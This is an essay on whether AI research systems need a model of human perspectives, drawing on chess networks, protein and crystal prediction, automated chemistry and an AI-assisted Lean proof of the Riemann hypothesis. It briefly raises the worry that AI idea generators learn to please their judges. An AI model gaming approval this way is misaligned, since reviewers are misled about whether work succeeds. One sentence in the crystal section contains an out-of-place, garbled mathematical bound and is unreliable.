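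However, AlphaZero also contained information that had little effect on its evaluations. McGrath and colleagues could predict Stockfish's imbalance score, which adjusts for particular combinations of pieces, from AlphaZero's early layers. But the score had almost no weight in explaining which positions AlphaZero rated highly, and they could not recover it from the final shared layer. Many patterns in the later layers matched no concept they could identify. Similarly, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) detected human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of another strong chess network, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers that contributed more to its strength.

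AlphaZero also differed from human players in that its range of first moves narrowed with training, while theirs widened over time. The untrained network rated White's 20 possible first moves about equally, which corresponds to log₂(20) ≈ 4.32 bits of uncertainty. Training reduced this to 2.86 bits, equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely moves. In recorded human games, uncertainty rose from 0.33 bits between 1400 and 1800, equivalent to little more than one move, to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century, equivalent to nearly four.

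Separate training runs sometimes produced different preferences too. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black has two main replies that many experts consider equally good. Two of four runs gave one of these replies a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave it less than 8%, although all four used the same program, rules and goal. When two research directions are about equally promising, even very similar machines might develop strong and opposite preferences.

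### New concepts for grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players did not already have. They compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred in a position with sequences it had considered and rejected. For each pair, they searched for a set of weights v, with as few large entries as possible, such that

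v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

at every step, where z is the list of numbers in one layer of the network. The weights then describe something that the preferred moves produce more of, or at least no less of, and Schut and colleagues treated this as a candidate concept. They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.

They then kept only the concepts that an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. To identify new concepts, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct a concept better than patterns from grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of those remaining. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both tests.

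Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The table shows how often they chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
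| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, provoking Black to advance a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up a queen for a bishop and a knight, which players normally consider a bad trade. The grandmasters called ideas like this clever and very nice, but also unnatural.

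So AlphaZero, which had never learned from people, found ideas that experts had missed and could appreciate. But the study was small, and the grandmasters' performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The study also had no comparison group that practised on unrelated puzzles, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may partly have learned to look for odd moves in general. Because the researchers selected concepts that another network could learn, the results do not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could absorb.

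The grandmasters and AlphaZero also shared the goal of winning. In one variant of chess, the aim is to lose all of one's pieces. A network trained on that game would probably still represent how many pieces each side has, but an extra queen would often be a liability. Two programs could therefore share a concept but assign it opposite values. Chess can show that a machine with a fixed goal does not need a model of people to discover what serves that goal, but not that a machine would choose the same goals as people.

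Research has no single goal like checkmate in chess, but some results help with many goals. A faster way to multiply large numbers saves time for almost anyone who calculates with them, and better batteries help almost anyone who needs to store energy. An AI system could look for such results by checking how many different tasks they make easier, without asking whether people approve of them. It is harder to predict whether a non-human intelligence would care about a theorem with no known use, such as Fermat's Last Theorem.

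Mathematics would allow a more direct experiment. The conjecturing system Minimo already learns without human text. Researchers could train many systems like it with different designs and rewards, let them also invent definitions, and record which definitions and lemmas most of them keep using. If the systems converged on the same ones, and these also appeared in textbooks, that would be good evidence that the standard for a valuable discovery comes from mathematics itself. If they converged on ones that textbooks don't contain, some of what makes human mathematics valuable would have to come from people.

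## Evidence from the natural sciences

In the natural sciences, a measurement can sometimes show both whether a result is correct and whether it is valuable, because people often want a result for its physical effects. For example, measuring how tightly a molecule binds to a protein shows whether a prediction was right and roughly how useful the molecule could be. A proof assistant, by contrast, can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it is valuable.

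### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. As Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) explain in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, the program first collects the sequences of related proteins from other organisms. According to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, these sequences show which amino acids have evolved together, which is a clue that they touch in the folded protein. A neural network then proposes a position for every atom except the hydrogens and refines the structure repeatedly. In training, its score depended mainly on how far its atoms were from the positions that experimenters had measured, an objective that does not depend on human perspectives.

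People had posed the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence more than 50 years before AlphaFold addressed it. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has given researchers the sequences of proteins whose structures are not yet public, and independent assessors have compared the predictions with the measured structures. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold's median error for protein backbones was smaller than the width of a carbon atom.

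Biologists could use AlphaFold's predicted protein structures immediately. Working out one structure by experiment took months or years. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) report that decades of experiments had covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. AlphaFold's predictions extended to nearly all human proteins. In *AlphaFold* (2025), Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues write that more than 3 million researchers have used a free database of over 200 million predicted structures. They also cite an independent analysis suggesting that researchers who use AlphaFold submit over 40% more new experimental structures, so the predictions seem to have encouraged experiments rather than replaced them.

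AlphaFold also avoided the selection problem, because nobody had to decide which proteins were interesting. Predicting the structure of a protein with 384 amino acids takes about a minute on one graphics processor. At that rate, a thousand processors could process 200 million proteins in less than five months. DeepMind could predict the structures of almost all known proteins and let biologists look up the ones they cared about. The same approach would fail for theorems, because there are infinitely many of them and few mathematicians know in advance which one they want.

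In Live Science's *AI may accelerate scientific progress*, the philosopher Alessandra Buccella argues that AlphaFold would have failed without the protein structures that scientists had already worked out. She is right that it depended on human work, but the position of an atom in a protein is information about the protein, not about what scientists want. The training data did slightly reflect human interests, because experimenters chose which proteins to study and under what conditions. Jumper and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaFold predicts the structure most likely to appear in the public archive of experimental results. Its predictions may therefore reflect some of the experimenters' habits, but it did not predict their judgments or model their minds. If predicting structures counts as valuable research, the stronger versions of the claim that AI systems must model human perspectives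 are false for at least one important problem.

Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of AlphaFold, announced in February 2026 that its system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of predicting how proteins bind to small molecules. In May, Callaway and Naddaf (2026) reported in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* that ESMFold2 had produced a much larger open atlas of proteins.

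### Crystals that nobody was waiting for

Google DeepMind also built GNoME, a system that predicts new crystals. Its objective was stability. A crystal is stable, in this sense, if its atoms could not lower their energy by rearranging into some mixture of other compounds. Suppose that element A has an energy of 0 and the known compound AB has an energy of −1.0 electronvolts per atom. Two atoms of A and one unit of AB together contain three A atoms and one B atom, with an average energy of

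(2 × 0 + 2 × (−1.0)) / 4 = −0.5 electronvolts per atom.

If a proposed crystal A₃B has an energy of −0.6, which is lower than the mixture's, the calculation predicts that it will not break down into A and AB. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, started from 48,000 known stable crystals and found 2.2 million structures with lower energy than every known mixture they could break down into. The new structures also had to be compared with one another, and DeepMind released about 385,000 of those still predicted to be stable.

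In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) welcomed GNoME's attempt but found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. GNoME's objective only partly covers these criteria. Low energy makes a crystal more credible, although chemists may still have no way to make it. The objective doesn't measure usefulness, and a stable crystal may have no use.

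Novelty is also hard to establish. Berkeley's A-Lab, an automated laboratory, tried to make 58 of the predicted crystals and reported 43 successes, seven of them partial. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance help navigate in the materials space* describes a program that compared all 43 with a database of known crystals. Within seconds it found a close match for every one, and two were already in the database with the same composition. Another had nearly the same structure as a known zinc chromium oxide, with iron in place of a quarter of the chromium. This crystal may not be comparable to the bound α ≤ n − ν + 17 because, as Krenn and Champion point out, a tiny modification can have serious consequences. A filter that rejected every near-copy would therefore also reject some good materials.

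AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and GNoME, which predicts stable crystals, both had objectives that a computer could check without human judgment. The main difference was that biologists already had questions about protein structures, while researchers had no existing need for most of the crystals. This supports the claim that the value of research depends on what people want to know, but it does not show that GNoME needed a model of people. Materials scientists could instead have given it a more demanding objective, such as finding a crystal that conducts electricity without resistance.

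According to Chip.pl's *Naukowcy mają się cieszyć, czy bać?* (2026), a machine-learning program picked promising candidates for superconductors, and physicists checked them with more exact calculations. A team at Rice University then made two of them, and experiments confirmed that both superconduct. They do so only below about 0.8 and 0.95 kelvin, so the result is more valuable as a demonstration of the method than as a source of useful materials.

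### Experiments designed by search

The physicist Mario Krenn has spent years building programs that design physics experiments. Many of the designs are meant to produce entangled photons, particles of light whose measured properties are linked in a way that classical physics cannot explain. Physicists choose the effect they want, and the program searches for a set-up that would produce it. Krenn and Champion report that these programs found designs that no human physicist could, including some for very sensitive gravitational-wave detectors, and that laboratories have built many experiments from them. One design from 2017 revealed a new way to generate entanglement.

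In 2021 Krenn's group introduced Theseus, which represents a quantum-optics experiment as a graph and removes everything the result does not need. The group still uses generalisations of it for most of its quantum-optics designs. Theseus simplifies its answers so that physicists can learn from them, but it does this with a rule about graphs that contains no information about any physicist.

But people did more than choose the target. In one case, Theseus found a way to entangle quantum bits, each of which has two basic states. The physicists recognised the structure that made the design work and extended it to systems with more states, which might be important for future quantum networks. A program could conceivably look for such extensions by testing each solution on related problems, but someone would still have to decide which related problems were worth testing.

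### Modelling scientists in order to predict or avoid them

Chemists first made KV[Cr(CN)₆] in 1999. In October 2026, more than 90 agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 identified it as a promising material for computer memory, because calculations suggest that it can sort electrons by their spin without producing an overall magnetic field. The Russian article *90+ агентов Claude Opus 5.5 за три дня помогли найти два магнитных* (2026) reports that a 2008 study had recorded this sorting, but the researchers were interested in how the compound behaves under pressure and did not follow it up. The property still needs to be measured. If it is confirmed, the compound's potential will have been overlooked for 27 years because the people who knew about the compound had other interests.

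Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, built a system that uses patterns of this kind deliberately. It models which scientists know about which materials:

1. Each paper becomes a link joining its authors to the materials and properties that it mentions.
2. The program starts at a property, such as ferroelectricity, and picks a random paper that mentions it. From that paper it picks a random author or material, then another paper connected to that author or material, and so on.
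3. It repeats these random walks many times, removes the authors' names from the resulting sequences, and treats each sequence as a sentence. A language-processing method then gives similar lists of numbers to items that appear in similar surroundings.
4. The program ranks materials by how similar their numbers are to those of the property, and predicts that the top 50 will turn out to have it.

The walks imitate how an idea could reach a scientist. Someone who studies ferroelectricity might hear about sodium nitrite from a co-author who once worked with it. A walk can follow the same route from the property to the co-author to the material. If no scientists connect two fields, walks will rarely cross between them.

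Sourati and Evans gave the system papers published before 2001 and checked its predictions against later discoveries. For three properties useful in energy technology, its predictions were right about twice as often, on average, as those of an earlier system that used only the words in papers' abstracts. For new uses of existing drugs against 100 diseases, the improvement was 43%. The largest gain was for COVID-19, where 36–38% of the drugs it proposed as of the start of 2020 entered clinical trials within a year, compared with 10% for the text-only system. Sourati and Evans describe this as an improvement of up to 400%, although 38% is slightly less than four times 10%.

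A clinical trial shows that doctors thought a drug was worth testing, not that it worked. The system correctly predicted, for example, that researchers would try progesterone. They began trials partly because fewer women than men were dying of COVID-19 and partly because the hormone reduces inflammation. The system had connected progesterone to coronaviruses through earlier papers on immunity and sex differences. A model of researchers ought to help predict what they will try, whether or not they are right.

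Author information also contributed less to the gain than the headline figure suggests. When Sourati and Evans made the walks avoid authors, the system still did much better than the text-only one, perhaps because it ignored vague words that had misled the text-only system. Leaving out the authors made little difference for well-studied topics such as solar cells. Information about people helped most when there was little relevant literature. In a follow-up, *Historical Anchors for Scientific Forecasting on Human-Aware Knowledge Graphs*, Wu, Barron and colleagues (2026) found that results also depend heavily on the number of walks, and that adding more can make the predictions worse. Their proposed method for choosing the number without knowing the later discoveries came within about two percentage points of the best choice in hindsight.

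Sourati and Evans then ran the idea in reverse, looking for promising hypotheses that scientists were unlikely to reach. They measured how far each material was from a property along chains of papers and authors, and used the text of the literature to estimate how plausible the connection was. In simplified form, with both quantities on the same scale,

score = (1 − |β|) × plausibility + β × distance,

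where β is a number between −1 and 1. Suppose that a familiar material has a plausibility of 0.9 and a distance of 0.2, while an obscure one has 0.8 and 0.9. When β is 0, only plausibility counts and the familiar material wins. When β is 0.25, the familiar material scores 0.725 and the obscure one 0.825. A negative β favours materials that scientists are likely to think of soon.

At higher values of β, scientists published fewer of the predicted connections and generally took longer to get to the ones they did publish. Sourati and Evans scored the unpublished predictions using physical theory for the energy materials and maps of interacting proteins for the diseases. The average scores held up until β reached about 0.4, and in the cases examined, they rose above the average for published discoveries before falling. Values of β between 0.2 and 0.3 were the most consistently promising. Nobody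 tested these hypotheses in a laboratory for the study, so the strength of the evidence that they are good depends on the theories behind the scores.

An AI system can deliberately avoid the human viewpoint only if it represents that viewpoint in some way. Evans told UChicago News, in *Human-aware A.I. helps accelerate scientific discoveries, new research shows*, that designing AI to make up for people's limitations requires studying human thinking more. A system that ignored scientists could still find an obscure material, but it could not predict whether another laboratory was about to publish the same result. Even in materials science, part of a discovery's benefit depends on how long people would otherwise have waited for it.

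However, the model that Sourati and Evans used records only who has worked with whom and on what, not what anyone believes or enjoys. A system also needs such a model only to add to what human scientists are doing. If a machine just had to find the best thermoelectric material, it could ignore those scientists.

### AI proposals before and after somebody tried them

In computer science, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared research ideas from humans and AI. Forty-nine researchers in natural language processing wrote one idea each, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed ideas on the same topics. The organisers chose the seven topics, such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy, and limited both the researchers and the agent to new ways of prompting language models.

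The agent wrote 4,000 short ideas for each topic, but only about 200 were distinct. It chose among them by comparing them in pairs. Si and colleagues had picked the language model for these comparisons because, when shown an accepted and a rejected conference paper, it identified the accepted one 71% of the time. The agent therefore selected its ideas with a model of human judgment, namely a predictor of reviewers' decisions.

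In a blind review, 79 experts rated the ideas the agent chose as more novel than the human ideas (5.6 against 4.8 out of 10) and about as good overall. When one of the researchers chose from the agent's ideas by hand, the overall ratings were somewhat higher, and the agent had also chosen only 17 of those 49 ideas. The human participants may not have submitted their best ideas, since most thought of one on the spot and, on average, they placed it at around the top 43% of their past ideas.

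Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones, assigned at random. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. The average scores out of 10 were:

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
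|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. With so few projects, their lower final scores could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain how much further their scores fell than the other group's. Reviewers of the original proposals had often assumed that a method would work. Once reviewers had results, many found that it barely improved on a simpler one. Some AI proposals had also impressed reviewers by including studies with native speakers or other experts, but the researchers replaced these with automatic tests to save time and money. Leaving out the six affected ideas did not change the conclusion.

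The fall in scores fits Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about systems that learn what their judges like. Si and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the agent may just have been poor at judging what would work. Either way, predicting approval was a bad substitute for running the experiment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is much weaker than current models, so the scores are a poor guide to how good AI ideas are now. Models' judgments may still differ systematically from experts'. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI-written reviews focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty.

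### Findings confirmed in a laboratory

Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses for biologists to test. Its developers asked it for existing drugs, and combinations of drugs, that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, and experiments on laboratory-grown cells supported some of its suggestions. The developers had chosen the disease, and according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), expert scientists guided the work and decided which experiments to run first. The same review describes ChemAgents, a system that physically carried out seven chemistry tasks, but people specified what it should make.

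A notable project in 2026 gave the machines more freedom. Google and the Polish company Molecule.one combined the Gemini 4 Argon model with Maria, a platform that runs a robotic chemistry laboratory. The project began on 2 October and within three days had produced an idea for a new reaction. The reaction removes a nitrogen atom from a molecule and joins the parts on either side with a carbon-carbon bond, a type of bond that is important in making drugs.

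The system took 30 minutes to plan 384 experiments, which chemists checked and adjusted. According to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, almost all of them failed to remove the nitrogen. The chemists worked out that two ingredients present in nearly every experiment were incompatible, which neither they nor the system had noticed. One experiment that happened to lack one of these ingredients worked. The chemists and the system then planned another 96 experiments, of which 37 succeeded. By 1 November the team had shown that the reaction works with a wide range of starting materials.

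Accounts differ on who chose the goal. The Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна, in *ШІ наближає "інопланетну науку"*, reports that researchers asked for a way to remove the nitrogen atom, whereas Inc. Russia reports that they let the system choose a promising direction. UA.News reports that people asked for a new reaction that would work in a single container, and the AI proposed removing the nitrogen. Whichever account is right, people had decided to look for a new way to make molecules, and a large literature already described the kinds of reaction chemists want.

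Because Gemini was trained on human writing, it is unclear, as with the theorem provers of 2026, whether it needed a model of human perspectives to choose this reaction. The next steps depended much less on people's views. The chemists had approved a plan with a serious flaw, so a perfect predictor of their approval would have approved it too. The experiments exposed the mistake. Much of the new method's value can also be measured, including how often it works and how many starting materials it works with. Inc. Russia reports that the team made 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues, and that one reagent costs less than a tenth as much as a specialised alternative.

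The researcher Stan Kamil Jastrzębski suggests that thousands of such projects running on their own could lead to "alien science", with methods and discoveries that depart from the usual human path. His own project has not reached that point, since the system invented facts when it interpreted papers and needed chemists to diagnose its failed experiments. Other developers deliberately leave the choice of question to people. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system in which an AI model proposes hypotheses and a scientist usually picks one, while another agent helps the scientist examine all the work done so far. Its developers say they chose this design because language models have been less successful at generating hypotheses than at coding or reviewing literature.

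Some programs set their own goals and learn to achieve them without relying on a language model's knowledge of what scientists want. *The Artificial Experimentalist* (2026) calls them autotelic agents. Earlier ones have explored the behaviour of networks of genes that control one another and of protocells, which are simple chemical systems that resemble living cells in some ways. An agent might try to produce a droplet that moves faster or divides more often than any it has observed, and a camera could record whether it succeeded. But the recording would not show whether the new behaviour matters, so scientists would have to look through the results or give the agent a further standard for judging them.

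### Which sciences have a cheap test of worth

Physical measurements can quickly show whether a result is valuable when people already want more of some quantity and a machine can measure it quickly. Structural biology meets this condition because many biologists need accurate protein shapes, and the design of optical experiments meets it once physicists have specified the effect they want. Much of synthetic chemistry also meets it, because a reaction that makes a wanted type of molecule cheaply and reliably is useful to many chemists, and a robotic laboratory can test hundreds of variations in days. In these areas, a machine can do valuable work with very little information about people, as long as someone supplies the target.

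The search for new materials is less suited to this approach. A computer can estimate whether a crystal is stable, but making the crystal takes much longer, and a material for a battery or computer chip needs many properties at once. A laboratory making ten of GNoME's crystals a day would need more than a century to make them all. Even stating the problem can be hard. Fernholz, in *A YC startup is putting $1M behind 5 unsolved materials science problems*, reports that the company Discovered Materials recruited professors to write five challenges for AI because the field lacks the clear yes-or-no questions of mathematics. Leading models spent several days on each problem and made little progress. Some of the challenges involve explaining effects that physicists already observe, and the quality of an explanation is harder to measure than whether a metal superconducts.

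Medicine has quick tests, but they measure only part of what matters. A drug that kills leukaemia cells in a dish may fail in patients or make them too ill to continue treatment. Isomorphic Labs (2026) raised $5 billion in November based on its drug-design system and encouraging early results, but its own medicines have not entered clinical trials yet, so nobody knows how well they work in patients.

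The test is weakest in research driven mainly by curiosity. A palaeontologist can date a fossil precisely, but its importance depends on which questions about the history of life it helps to answer. The same is true of a new behaviour in a droplet or a faint object in a telescope image. A machine could rank such findings without modelling human perspectives, by how much they change its predictions, but it might then rank an unexpected pattern of dust on the telescope's mirror as highly as a new kind of star.

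## Whether a result is valuable before anyone understands it

A machine could rank its discoveries perfectly without helping people understand why any of them is true. Many mathematicians would consider that work unfinished. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston described the mathematician's job as advancing human understanding of mathematics, with proving theorems only one part of it. If he is right, a research system has to help people understand something. To do that, it seems to need a model of its readers, because whether an explanation works depends on what they already know.

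### Understanding as the purpose of research

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They used a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Thurston thought the controversy that followed had little to do with doubts about the theorem. People wanted to understand why it was true, and the computer's work did not help them.

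Thurston also described how his proofs had driven other mathematicians out of a field. In the 1970s he quickly proved a series of theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, and wrote them up in the usual dense style. Within a few years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of the subject because Thurston was "cleaning it out". When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into teaching others his way of thinking, and that field grew. The two fields differed in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about what caused the growth. But it suggests that a stream of correct theorems can leave a research community worse off.

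The same essay lists many ways to think about a derivative, including the slope of a curve, an instantaneous speed and what one sees when zooming in on a graph. Once someone has proved these equivalent, the choice between them doesn't affect whether a proof assistant accepts a proof, but it still matters to a teacher because a student who finds one of them obvious may be baffled by another.

Several statements from 2026 express the same view of the purpose of mathematics as Thurston. According to the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, proofs impart understanding as well as certainty. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) argues that mathematical institutions should focus on deepening human understanding as AI transforms research. The Clay Mathematics Institute said on 4 December that the principles behind its Millennium Prize rules include both correctness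 and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

These are good reasons to accept the value claim for much of mathematics. They support the representation claim only if the machine that finds a result must also explain it. Otherwise, a person or another machine could explain it.

### What an unexplained result is worth

Aspirin relieved pain for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. His explanation helped chemists design related drugs. A research system that found a drug like aspirin would still have done something valuable even if it could not explain how the drug worked.

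An unexplained theorem can be useful as well. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved many results on the assumption that the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. One is a test for prime numbers that Gary Miller published in 1976. It runs a quick calculation on a number n with different starting values. Eric Bach later showed that, if the generalised hypothesis holds, some starting value no greater than

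2(ln n)²

will expose any n that is not prime. For a number with 100 digits, about 106,000 starting values are therefore enough. A proof of the hypothesis makes this guarantee unconditional, whether or not anyone can follow the proof. The practical gain is small, since mathematicians have had a fast test that needs no such assumption since 2002, but the same reasoning applies to every other theorem that depended on the hypothesis.

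How much people learn from the bare fact that a statement is true depends on what they expected. Someone who was already 99% sure of the Riemann hypothesis gains only

log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 0.014 bits

from hearing that it is true. Someone equally sure of Erdős's unit distance conjecture gained log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 6.6 bits from hearing that it was false. Most number theorists had believed the Riemann hypothesis for decades, so they were mainly hoping for an explanation. James Maynard of the University of Oxford, whom Hindustan Times quotes, said that mathematicians really wanted to know why it was true. Terence Tao had made a related point in a March interview reported in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. He said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or a new connection between distant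 areas.

### How Alpöge and Claude found a proof

The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x, and li(x) a standard estimate of that number. The hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that, for some constant C and all x from 2 upwards,

|π(x) − li(x)| ≤ C √x ln x.

There are 78,498 primes up to a million, for example, and the estimate is too high by about 130. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the points where the zeta function equals zero. The generalised version that Alpöge and Claude proved covers related functions, called Dirichlet L-functions, that describe primes that fit a pattern, such as ending in 7.

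Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved both versions. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that the proof came from months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance, whereas most of OpenAI's October results took a single prompt.

Alpöge chose the approach. He built on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a similar statement in a simpler setting where polynomials play the part of whole numbers. To limit how many solutions an equation can have, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero at every solution many times over. A nonzero polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If each solution counts m times, then

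number of solutions ≤ D / m.

A polynomial of degree 1,000 whose zeros each repeat 20 times can have at most 50 distinct zeros. Mathematicians use derivatives to detect repeated zeros, but whole numbers have no obvious derivatives.

In his announcement, excerpted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, Alpöge explains that he had been combining two ideas in a simplified version of the problem and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real one. These ideas led them to consider chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, with each lift imitating a repeated zero. Claude then suggested using √X lifts for a sum over primes and their powers up to X, so a sum up to a million would need about a thousand lifts. Alpöge says this was one of tens of steps that amazed him, and that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

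Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes a result that the mathematician did not fully understand. He admitted in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. He relied on a machine-written summary to describe them and warned that his account "might make zero sense".

Riemann posed the problem, Stepanov supplied a model for the argument, and Alpöge decided how to adapt it. But the length Claude proposed for the chain was right because it made the argument work, whether or not a reader would like it.

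### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, with about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. At a minute a line, one person would need more than 140 working years to read it. The code was real, but he also said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, a figure some newspapers repeated. According to Techno-Science (2026), he withdrew that claim on 23 November, saying it had been a joke, and apologised for the reactions.

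Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had listed four questions to ask about such code: whether the formal statement matches the famous problem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether the proof depends on a bug in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four within a day of the announcement in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and declared full confidence in the proof.

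The first question needed human judgment, because somebody had to know what Riemann meant. Experts had already settled it by vetting the definition of the hypothesis in Mathlib. The volunteers put that definition in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved the same statement.

Computers could do the rest of the checking. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also ran independently written checkers, one of which, nanoda, accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version of Lean's kernel is unlikely to occur in another. Two of the checkers also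 came with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is sound.

None of these programs represents what a mathematician finds clear or surprising. They left people knowing that the proof is correct without knowing what the proof is, as Buzzard described it in a Hindustan Times article.

### Making the proof shorter

Alpöge himself called the original code "full of garbage". On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted two rewritten versions that prove the same five theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, more than 99% fewer than the original, and the readable edition has about 300,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reports on his page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the compact edition had passed all the checks he ran by 26 November (Rubinstein,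 2026).

The goal of shortening a proof can be defined without any reference to people. A program can delete a lemma, run the checker again and keep the change if the proof still works. People benefit too, since at a minute a line the compact edition would take about 32 working weeks to read instead of 140 years. Yet the edition meant for readers is four times as long as the compact one. Past a certain point, making a proof shorter is a different goal from making it readable, and a line count measures only length.

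### Making the proof understandable

*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean. Another result, on the Euler equations for fluid flow, had both a human-readable paper and a Lean version.

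Rubinstein began digesting the proof almost at once. With Claude, Codex and Gemini, he produced a 164-page guide by 21 November and a 265-page second version a day later. The guide covers only the original hypothesis, which it deduces from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers, and two estimates derived from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, but proves none of them outright. It also identifies what it takes from the Lean code. Lean has already established that the theorem is true, but there is still no account that a person can follow from beginning to end.

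The additions in the second version show how explaining differs from proving. Rubinstein worked through the simplest case, the lemniscate (a curve shaped like a figure eight), in full. The general proof does not need this example, and a program trying to shorten the text would delete it. It is there because people often understand a general construction better after seeing a specific case. Rubinstein also aimed for the style of classical analytic number theory, which suits some readers better than others.

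Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reported on 1 December that Rubinstein had set out the basic argument in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct mathematical objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. In a simple case, a whole number divisible by 1,024 but smaller than 1,024 in size must be zero. Two much longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, follow the argument step by step and connect it to the Lean code. AI did much of the work on both, and nobody had yet reviewed either in full. In Zagreb, a team led by Siniša Slijepčević used its own AI platform, Aleph, to turn the whole proof into an article in a few days. Slijepčević said in srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* that the team's article seemed to be the first readable account of the entire proof, and that its logical structure was much easier to follow than the original's.

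Mathematicians disagree about whether Alpöge should have waited for such an account. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, comparing him to someone who finds the right book in a library of all possible books and takes it off the shelf. Calegari wrote that having a proof is now clearly different from understanding it, and that work on the Riemann hypothesis could begin.

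### Which tasks require a model of the reader

Finding, checking, shortening and explaining the Riemann proof were separate tasks, and different people and programs did much of the work on each. Explaining is the only one that clearly requires a model of the reader. A system that finds a theorem can leave the explaining to others, so Thurston's view of mathematics does not by itself show that every research system must model people.

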